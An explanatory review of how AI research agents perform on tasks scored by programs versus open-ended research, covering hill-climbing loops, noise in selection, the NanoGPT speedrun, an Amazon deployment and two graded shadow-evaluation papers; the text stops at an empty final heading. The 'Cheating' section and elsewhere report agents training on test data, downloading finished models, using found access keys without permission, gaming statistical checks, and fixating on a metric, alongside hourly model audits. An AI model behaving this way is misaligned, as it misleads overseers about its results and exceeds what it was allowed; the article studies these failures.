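# Failure modes of AI agents on open-ended and on verifiable research tasks

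## What makes a research task verifiable or open-ended

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a code editor, a web browser and rented processors. Companies and academic groups now use agents for research, especially AI research, where an agent can write the code, run the experiment and draft the paper entirely on a computer. Results so far depend heavily on whether a program or a person judges the work. On tasks that a program scores, the strongest models have overtaken human specialists. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needs less than half the experimental computing of the best experts recruited for the study to reach the same score. On research that only a person can judge, agents have done much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues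 (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers rejected both of the agents' manuscripts. Those agents ran on older models, so the two results are not exactly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to need explaining.

### Agents, scaffolds and verifiers

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop to run in. On each turn of the loop, the model reads its instructions and the record of earlier turns, then writes a command. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same arrangement and notes that it lets agents make plans and pursue goals with much less human oversight.

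A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a run lasting days the scaffold has to compress older parts of the record. Kirgis and colleagues link this compression to instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following instructions from the start of the run.

A verifier is a program or procedure that scores a result without human judgement. Examples include software test suites, proof checkers, and scripts that measure a model's loss (its error when predicting text it has not seen). A task is verifiable if a verifier can measure success at it. An open-ended task has no agreed score, and the researcher must decide what would count as an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, lists several advantages of verifiers. They return the same score every time, they cost almost nothing to run, and flattery does not affect their scores.

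An agent with a verifier can hill-climb by repeatedly making a change, scoring it, and keeping it if the score rises. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay by the engineer Philipp Schmid, uses the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project as its simple example. In that project, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the edit only if the loss drops. Bad ideas do little harm because the agent can test each one in a few minutes and discard it.

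Verification also depends completely on the score reflecting how well the agent did the intended task. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way the task's designers did not intend. When Jaffe and Sherburn audited their agents' work, the most common violation was training on the validation set, the data set aside for checking the model. A model trained on that data can score well on it without doing as well on new data.

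### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers use verifiers to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. When a program judges the outputs, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a full recipe. For each question, the model generated 16 answers. In mathematics, a rule compared the final result with the known solution; in programming, the answer had to pass a set of test cases. The training algorithm then gave each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each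 correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Although the model was shown no worked examples of good reasoning, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

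### The steps of a research project

Unlike a mathematics problem, a research project doesn't start with the question already written, and the scored part is usually a short stretch in the middle. A project to find out whether a small language model learns more from a little clean text than from a lot of messy text runs roughly as follows.

1. Choosing a question. The researcher decides that text quality is worth some weeks of work, and that other people would care about the answer.
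2. Proposing experiments. There are many ways to test the idea, such as filtering text by source, by spelling or by topic, and only a few are worth paying for.
3. Designing them. The researcher fixes the size of the model, the amount of text, the comparison group, and how often to repeat each run.
4. Reading the results. The clean text wins by half a percent. That may be a finding or it may be the ordinary variation between one run and the next.
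5. Revising or starting again. Some setbacks call for a repair. Others call for backtracking, which means abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier choice.
6. Writing up. The paper has to state what the experiments support, and connect it with what others have found.
7. Being judged. Reviewers, and later other researchers, decide whether the work is sound and whether it matters.

Researchers usually repeat the middle steps of this list several times before they write anything. They are guided by what is commonly called research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what the results mean. Jaffe and Sherburn quantify the experimental part of research taste with a compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the researcher needs to reach it. If the expert needs 20 processor-hours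 and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Because the multiplier requires a score that both are trying to reach, it doesn't measure how well a researcher chooses problems.

Companies divide work similarly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how new employees carry out tasks specified by someone else, more experienced ones work out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Anthropic reported that Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

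When a task has a verifier, much of this list is done before the agent starts. Whoever wrote the scoring program has already chosen the question and decided what counts as progress. Judging a result then mostly means comparing two numbers, which takes seconds. Without the program, all of that work remains. Kirgis and colleagues argue that hill-climbing cannot do it, because no sequence of small scored changes will select the hypotheses worth testing, identify what evidence would settle a question, or show when to start over.

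### Verifiability as a matter of degree

Most real tasks fall somewhere between fully verifiable and fully open-ended. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the score closely tracks the solution's true quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A task can have some of these properties and lack others. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a whole population takes years.

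Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing a check in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem quick to mark, and enough test cases can show whether a program works without anyone reading it line by line. So when an agent does well on a "verifiable" research task, some of the credit belongs to whoever built the check, since building it can be harder than doing the task.

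*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a sound test can prove a program wrong, but a program that passes may still have a fault that no test covers. Similarly, a reviewer can point to a missing comparison or a miscalculated statistic in a research paper, but a paper without such faults may still have no finding worth reporting.

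When no program can check an answer, developers can build a substitute. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes one that has become popular, the rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model marks each criterion separately, and the marks are combined into a single reward. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, but they make it rely heavily on the model that does the marking. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that an open-ended request can have many valid answers, each meeting some parts of the request and missing others, and that a single mark doesn't show which parts. A related substitute is a reward model trained on preferences between pairs of answers. In the final stage of training, DeepSeek limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because *DeepSeek-R1* found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

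### Two questions to ask of a research task

For research, two questions sort most cases well enough. Does someone give the agent the question? And does someone give it the score?

The agent gets both in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. It also gets both in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's set of eight AI-development tasks, though it has to choose its own method and decide which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn also made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the agent knows that a hidden score exists but not how it is calculated. They did so because frontier research rarely comes with a clean measure of progress, and researchers usually have to build their own.

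In a shadow evaluation, a method introduced by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent receives the question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent may ask AI reviewers for their opinion along the way, but it has no score that reliably rises as the research improves. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) does not even provide a question. The agent gets a recent paper and its code, with no suggested gap or hypothesis, then proposes five small experiments and sets the threshold that each one has to pass.

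| Task | Question | Score | What the agent has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Given | Given: training time at a set quality | Which changes to try |
| TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn | Given | Given: a validation score for each submission | Which experiments to run, and what their results mean |
| TasteVal with its score withheld | Given | Hidden | The same, plus how to measure progress |
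| Shadow evaluation, by Kirgis and colleagues | Given | None; the original authors grade the paper | The same, plus what would count as an answer |
| rTaste, by Kanke | Not given | None; other models judge the experiments | What to ask, and which experiments could answer it |

The table leaves out one combination, in which the agent chooses the question and a program scores the result. Mathematics comes close, since an agent could pick its own conjecture and submit a proof to a proof checker. But the checker would test only whether the proof is correct, not whether the theorem is deep, so it wouldn't score the agent's choice of question.

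The two questions are also useful because "open-ended" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Jaffe and Sherburn apply the word to TasteVal's tasks, all of which have scoring programs. Anthropic applies it to a project in which Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and presents the project as the first demonstration of Claude running open-ended research from end to end. Kirgis and colleagues list the same project among the automatically verifiable tasks. Their label seems to fit better, because although the agents designed every experiment, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. That puts the project in the same category as TasteVal. Reports about "open-ended research" that appear to contradict each other may be about different kinds of task, so it is important to check this before comparing their claims.

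### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement helps produce the next. Anthropic defines the full version as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes recursion from two simpler kinds of improvement. An agent that edits code and reruns the test has improved the code but not itself. An agent that adds a lasting tool to its own scaffold has improved itself, but the change is recursive only if it also makes the system better at finding further improvements.

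Forecasters care which kinds of task agents can do because the answer affects how much agents can speed up AI progress. Agents that hill-climb well could already drive much of that progress if most of it comes from scored work, such as making training code faster. But if progress is limited by the choice of questions, its speed will still depend on people. Forecasts treat research taste as a multiplier, since an agent that needs half as much computing to reach a given result benefits as much as one with processors twice as fast.

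## How agents work on tasks with an automatic score, and where that fails

### The hill-climbing loop

Agents follow much the same loop on any task that has a verifier. Karpathy's autoresearch is a convenient example because it is only about 630 lines of code. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure and describes adapting the program for use at Amazon. Each round of the loop has five steps.

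1. Propose a change. The agent reads the training script and the notes from earlier rounds, then edits the script. It might change the learning rate or the shape of the network.
2. Run it. The edited script trains a small language model for exactly five minutes.
3. Score it. An evaluator that the agent cannot edit measures the model's loss on text held back from training.
4. Keep it or discard it. If the loss fell, the edited script becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent goes back to the previous version.
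5. Record it. The agent logs the change and its score, so that later rounds can use the result.

The agent then repeats the loop until time or money runs out.

An agent's progress depends on the score, which has to be fast and take little computing power because most changes fail. At five minutes per run, an agent can test roughly 100 changes overnight. One of Amazon's systems took 9 to 19 hours per round and completed a little over 60 rounds in ten weeks.

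The score must also have little noise. Two runs of the same training script end with slightly different losses because they start from different random weights. If these losses have a standard deviation of σ and the agent runs the old and new scripts n times each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A real improvement of size d equals three standard errors when n = 18σ²/d². That means 18 runs of each script when d = σ, and 72 when d = σ/2. Late in a search, when only small improvements remain, an agent can therefore use most of its computing to distinguish them from noise.

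Finally, the score has to be hard to game. Autoresearch measures loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so an agent can't improve its score just by changing how the model splits up text (Garry's List, *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*). STEMBench, a set of twelve problems from physics, astronomy and neuroscience, has more elaborate defences (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*). In two of the problems, the agent infers physical conditions on the Sun from its light. The score includes the term √(RF), where R measures how well the agent recovered those conditions and F how well its model reproduces the light. An agent with a perfect F and an R of zero would get half marks from a simple average, but it gets nothing from √(RF). In another problem, the agent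 estimates a range for an unknown quantity. Narrower ranges score better, so the scoring rule also penalises ranges that miss the true value too often.

### What agents have achieved

The NanoGPT speedrun provides some of the most detailed public evidence. On its optimizer track, contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training) and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps a small model needs to reach a loss of 3.28. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which the company had two agents work on this track, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7. They made about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

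However, the agents had a lot of help. They could read the public submissions of human contestants, and both agents' best recipes relied on a method a contestant had published. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In one phase, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

In August 2026 Prime Intellect tried again without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting more than a week. The agents started from 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, and Opus 5 closed 54%. GPT-5.5, which had reached 2,950 steps in May, reached only 3,234 this time, closing 8% of the gap. Its best run lasted about a day, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the May results depended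 heavily on other people's ideas.

Almost all the models found the same good ideas, but they differed in how carefully they experimented. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 discarded a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, and after each improvement they removed parts of the recipe that had stopped helping. They also retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already ruled out.

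None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found this surprising and could not tell whether it reflected the contest or a limit of the models. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, also judged agents' contributions relatively shallow in four official speedrun records from late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an agent alongside a person. In July, METR (2026) compared agents' progress with the cost of human progress. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary runs, it estimated the agents' "expenditure horizon" at between $0 and $3,000. Both findings predate the newest models.

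*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, one processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The benchmark pairs each of seven tests with each of four base models, for 28 combinations. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers. Agents did better when the target was narrow. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one model to 89% on a test of calling software tools, which beat the developer's version.

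These results are from March 2026, and agents have improved since. In *Singularity-Bench* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat human-built baselines on tasks that include training a model from scratch and making a model run faster. The agent started its main pre-training run within 44 minutes and planned it so that the learning rate would reach zero just before the deadline.

Agents also do well on scored problems from other sciences. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a comparison in which each agent received a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it using development data. Hidden test cases decided the final score. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of the 100 tasks, and by more than five points on 72. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat the expert solution on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7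 on 61. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so the gap between 86 and 81 could easily be chance, though the gap between 86 and 61 is much harder to explain by chance.

The size of the improvements varies widely. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave four older agents 20 scientific benchmarks, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, improved on the baselines by 10.4% on average. Three benchmarks account for about 60% of the total gain, and the average gain on the other 17 was just under 5%. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) asked 16 agents to speed up 32 programs. The two Claude agents each at least doubled the speed of 22 or more programs. The other 14 agents together produced 412 correct programs, but 125 of these were less than 1.25 times as fast as the originals.

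On STEMBench, at least one model beat the expert reference on seven of the twelve problems. No model beat it on the other five, which required the agent to estimate its own uncertainty, infer hidden causes, or classify patients from hospitals it had no data on. Avanesyan and colleagues note that some errors in such work give no visible sign. For example, a classifier may have learned to recognise which hospital a brain scan came from, and only testing it on data from other hospitals will reveal this.

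Agents can pursue several lines of edits at once. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, runs an evolutionary search that keeps a collection of candidate programs, uses a language model to propose variations, and scores each one automatically. Because it keeps several candidates, a weaker one can still lead to a better program. Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, the project on weaker models supervising stronger ones, also ran agents in parallel. Kirgis and colleagues note that these agents did better than humans in a limited comparison.

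### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most reliable verifiers. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, so its result has no noise and is very hard to game. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

A proof checker gives an agent much less guidance than a loss does. It can confirm each lemma, but it doesn't give a higher score to a proof strategy that is closer to working, so the agent can't hill-climb towards a proof as it can towards a lower loss.

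### Selection from noise

An agent that tests many changes and keeps the best will find apparent improvements even when there are none. Suppose it tries 100 variants of a training script that are all equally good, and runs each one once. The scores differ only by chance, with standard deviation σ. On average the best of the 100 will look about 2.5σ better than it really is. The exact expression for n variants, if the noise follows a normal distribution, is

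σ · n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it lying below x. This gives 1.5σ for 10 variants, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.9σ for 10,000, so the illusion grows with the length of the search.

The August speedrun shows how large this effect is. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times and get an average loss below 3.27859, rather than 3.28. Prime Intellect set this margin so that a recipe no better than 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. That implies a single-run σ of about 0.0013. If 100 variants all have a true loss of 3.2800 and each is run once, the luckiest will score about 3.2767, which would look like a clear record.

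Repeating the run with new seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) exposes the mistake. Eight such runs will average close to 3.2800, with a standard error of 0.0013/√8, or about 0.0005. The agent should leave the original run out of this average, since it was chosen for being lucky. It should also be selective about which variants it confirms. If it put all 100 through the eight-run test, each with a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%.

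In a real search, some variants are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true differences between variants have a standard deviation of τ and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of σ, the expected genuine share is τ²/(τ² + σ²). When τ equals σ, about half of the lead will remain when the runs are repeated. When τ is a third of σ, only a tenth will. An agent can therefore trust single runs early in a search, when there are large improvements to find, but not later, when the remaining improvements are small.

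Some agents deal with noise well. Prime Intellect gave its agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. Those runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating a script with the same seed changes the loss a little, because the processors aren't fully deterministic. This variation is much smaller than that between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute by comparing two recipes on the same seed.

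If a model scores well because the test questions happen to suit it, rerunning it on the same questions with new seeds will mostly reproduce the lucky score. Suppose 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, answer the same 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 2.2 percentage points, so the best model will appear to be about 5.6 points better than it is. A held-out test fixes this by using a second set of questions that played no part in the search. It also exposes overfitting, which occurs when an agent tunes its work to quirks of the development data.

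*AgentSWE* (2026) used a held-out test to evaluate agents' attempts to improve other AI agents. Across 1,225 comparisons, the modified agent did better than the original in 175, worse in 125 and the same in 925. Only five of the individual optimization runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in two of those the modified agent did worse. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's version gained 12 percentage points, but that was only three test cases out of 25.

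The same problem affects the results reported for agents. Chandran and colleagues describe an improvement of 1.82 times over a hand-tuned baseline at Amazon, based on the best of 11 evaluation dates. That date was about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which was an improvement of 1.63 times. The paper gives both figures, and the average is the better one for planning. Similarly, Prime Intellect generally started at least three runs per model and continued the best. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, so the ten-step difference between Opus 5 at 2,920 and Kimi K3 at 2,930 doesn't show which is the better researcher.

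The safest habit is to decide how to choose a winner before seeing any scores. *Singularity-Bench* credits Opus 5.5, among other things, with fixing its selection rules in advance and applying them to held-out evaluations.

### Cheating

Reward hacking is a separate problem from noise, which misleads agents that are trying to do the task. *PostTrainBench* found three forms of reward hacking: some agents trained their model on the test questions, some downloaded a finished model instead of training one, and some found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. Training on the test questions resembles the violation that Jaffe and Sherburn saw most often in TasteVal.

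Good rules can prevent much of this. In earlier speedrun experiments, models exploited the statistical test by choosing how many runs to count, and they ended runs too early. Prime Intellect responded by fixing the number of runs, the seeds and the checking program. It also had another language model audit every run hourly. After hundreds of reports with no sign of cheating, the company replaced the hourly audits with less frequent checks. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one contest with a simple score and no internet access.

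When a team of agents shares a log, cheating also makes the recording step of the loop risky. Agents use the log to learn from each other's successes, and an undetected cheat will appear in it as one of the most successful entries. It seems wise to remove cheats from the log before other agents read and build on them.

### Stagnation

Even an honest agent with a good score usually makes most of its progress early. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, followed five models for 12 hours on 134 tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score closely follows the curve

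S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time to get halfway there, and β controls how quickly the curve bends. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling is 55%, the halfway time is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. The formula gives a score of about 30% after one hour, 48% after six and 51% after twelve, so the second six hours add only about three points. These are averages, and a model may still make a late breakthrough on a particular task.

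Progress slows partly because easy improvements run out, which happens to people too, but agents appear to slow down sooner. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team. Raileanu said that when agents and human experts work on the same open problems, agents improve early and then stall, while people continue to improve with more time. Raileanu's explanation is that agents are good at varying and combining known methods, and that a hill-climber can only reach the top of the hill it started on. If every small change lowers the score, the loop rejects them all, even when a very different design would do much better.

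In the May speedrun, the two agents behaved differently at that point. Codex carried on almost without a pause but spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours in its first run because it repeatedly concluded that it had exhausted its options and waited for a person to reply, against its instructions. It still had options, since its best result before the two agents exchanged notes was 3,100 steps and later runs cut this to 2,930. Even the 3,100-step recipe relied on a method that Claude Code found only because a restart led it to look at the contest's latest public submissions. Prime Intellect concluded that agents on long tasks should check such sources regularly.

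The agents also tended to add components to a recipe and rarely tried removing any. When staff had them test removing each component in turn, the Claude recipe became about 20 steps faster. Another common mistake was trying a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. A good method can easily lose to a worse one that has been tuned, and the agents abandoned several directions that may have deserved more time.

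### Five failures in production

Chandran and colleagues give a rare account of hill-climbing agents used inside a company. They used autoresearch for twelve weeks to improve two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system, running more than 220 experiments. System A learns a numerical description of each book, and its score is how often a book's six nearest neighbours include the customer's next purchase. System B sorts books into nested groups, and its score is how similar the books in each group are. A round on System A cost about 760 times as much as a round on System B. The first four failures in the table appeared in both systems, and the fifth appeared only in System B.

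| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fragility | In one run, 11 of 30 rounds failed because the evaluator timed out, until a person stepped in | On System A, a second agent repairs each script before it runs |
| Memory decay | The agent tried 100 passes over the data at least six times, despite a written instruction not to | Notes carry over from job to job, which reduced the repeats but did not end them |
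| Stagnation | One run spent five rounds on an old design, with scores staying within ±0.008 | On System A, a third agent suggests a new direction, but only when progress stalls |
| Ignoring cost | The agent proposed a model that needed far more memory, without mentioning the expense | Checks before expensive runs; automatic undo after cheap ones |
| Metric fixation | The agent raised its score by making groups so small that many held one book | Additional metrics, explanations of their purpose, and human checks between runs |

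Scores on System A rose as the team added these agents. The hand-tuned baseline took four engineer-weeks and scored 3.79%. A single agent that could change only settings reached 3.73%, and one that could rewrite the code reached 4.17%. The score rose to 5.48% with the repairing agent, and to 6.90% on the best date with the critic. These were successive stages of one project, so the later versions also benefited from weeks of accumulated work, and the paper acknowledges that this was not a controlled comparison. There is more direct evidence for the repairing agent, which corrected 14 faults on its first use. One of them would have made a job meant for eight processors run on only one for more than ten hours.

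The critic's value is harder to establish. It intervened when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five rounds. In its most useful message, it told the main agent that the problem was the input data, not the model, and that the agent should describe each book by the other books people bought with it. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three rounds. System B had no critic, and a person made the equivalent changes of direction between runs.

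In one case, the agent did more than adjust what it was given. The hand-tuned version of System A covered about 17% of the catalogue, because it could describe only books with a record of being bought alongside others. While working on something else, the agent noticed the gap and, without being asked, designed a way to describe the remaining books from their text. But it could see the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data. The paper suggests that without them, the agent would have kept optimising the 17% indefinitely.

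The researchers did not solve the agent's metric fixation. After the agent began producing single-book groups, they limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. In more than 150 rounds, the agent never met the targets for similarity, genre consistency and group size at the same time, and it never checked whether the three were compatible. The researchers concluded from the accumulated failures that a trade-off between the targets was built into the problem, and they designed a separate processing step outside the model the agent had been improving.

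## Two open-ended research projects from start to finish

Amazon's agents always had a score to raise, though a flawed one, but agents had none in the two shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues describe in an August 2026 paper. The team, led from Princeton University, took its questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An author of each paper graded the agent's attempt on a conference review form.

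### The two questions

The first question was whether researchers can break the "personas" of language models down into separate traits, measure them and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A persona is a stable pattern of behaviour, such as caution or flattery. Developers can also influence it with a prompt, or by "steering", which alters the model's internal activity while it runs. The agent had to produce a method for shifting chosen traits, evidence on whether the traits are independent and can be combined, and at least one test of their effect on a behaviour the agent had not trained for.

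The second question concerns models that use tables of data to predict things such as which hospital patients will be readmitted. One kind, the prior-fitted network, reads example rows with known answers alongside new rows without them, and fills in the missing answers without further training. The best known is TabPFN. Their accuracy depends on new rows resembling the examples. If a hospital begins to admit different kinds of patients, accuracy can drop without anyone noticing, because the hospital learns who was readmitted only much later.

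The agent had to design an alarm that detects such a drop from the new rows alone. The alarm also had to distinguish harmful changes in the data from harmless ones, because many changes are harmless and staff soon ignore an alarm that goes off for all of them. The agent could inspect the model's internals, and its method had to rely on something specific to prior-fitted networks.

The human researchers wrote both questions without hinting at promising approaches. They helped set budgets that they thought were large enough to answer the questions.

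### The set-up and the human interventions

Both agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its second-highest reasoning setting on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had a Linux computer, web access, credits for renting graphics processors, and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any point, keep a research log, and delegate work to subagents.

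One subagent served as a reviewer and saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review template. The agents were also told to consult three outside AI reviewing tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. The last is a paid tool, and each agent had one $60 credit for it.

The team first made two pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off. Those agents skimmed the literature and returned unreadable papers within a few days. They also settled on an approach too early, so for the main runs the team required agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged sooner that they had explored enough. The team also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes, some based on a single example, and did not fix the main problems.

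People intervened three times in the main runs, apart from routine help such as supplying credentials.

1. They patched a fault in OpenClaw that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. After the patch, each crash reset the session and sent the agent back to its project files with a short summary of the error.
2. They extended the original deadline of 120 hours by 24 hours, which made six days in all. Both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a "weak reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time.
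3. They asked both agents to rewrite their papers, because the first versions were too hard to read.

### The Personas run

The Personas agent budgeted 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after about five hours without testing the other two.

The agent fine-tuned a model separately towards each of five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). It then subtracted the original weights from each fine-tuned version to get a direction in "weight space" that represents the trait. It planned to report that these traits carry over to behaviour it had not trained for. When an early test found no such effect, it dropped the claim and used its compute to confirm the negative result on several sizes of the Qwen model and on Llama 3.

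The first reviewer rejected the agent's draft, scoring it 3 out of 10. The agent then ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had demanded. In one, it compared its method, which changed the weights, with a steering method given the same training budget. Changing the weights worked no better, which overturned the paper's main claim.

The agent then reported that it had finished, although its own grade for the paper was still below "weak accept". After the extension, it spent nine hours on a new method, using three processors, but the method failed decisively. It recorded the failure and stopped, having used just over a third of its model credits.

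### The TabPFN run

The TabPFN agent looked for a warning signal inside the model, such as how much attention the model pays to its example rows or how its output responds to small changes. It considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours remaining. It continued to explore into the second day, but committed to a negative main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. It argued that a detector built on the model's internals could not do better than one that ignored them.

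Most of its evidence came from real tables that it had altered artificially. It used data with naturally occurring shifts only in a final set of experiments, to support what it had already concluded.

The agent spent the rest of the run defending its conclusion. Four rented machines crashed repeatedly until it found and fixed the cause, a missing system directory. It then went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". A second table model seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked its statistics and found an error. It stopped with three and a half hours left. After the deadline was extended, it kept revising and submitted the final version two hours before the new deadline, with 59% of its model credits unspent.

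In about 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never accepted a paper. Of the three outside tools, the Stanford one recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two were much more critical. Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. When a review challenged the basis of the work, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the Personas paper, observed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, the next one was less interesting.

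### The grades

Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1, a "strong reject".

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
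| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Africa objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand, without a theory to justify them. The agent's main measure also risked being circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then scored them by counting words typical of that trait. The agent needed to produce harmful behaviour to test whether traits affect it, but failed to produce any. Africa thought this was largely because the training texts were small and homemade.

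Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work, which Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent had also proposed an alternative alarm that used only the model's predictions. Nguyen judged that this either duplicated one published method or reproduced part of another, and the paper described it differently in the main text and the appendix. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial shifts and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

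Both graders found the writing very hard to follow. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they ran onto a tenth page, past the nine-page limit. The agents also cited far fewer references than the human researchers, 16 versus 52 for Personas and 36 versus 69 for TabPFN.

The papers had some value. Nguyen confirmed from experience that the signals the agent rejected don't work, and praised the paper's honesty about its limitations. Africa was interested in a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it misbehave more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

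### What the human researchers found

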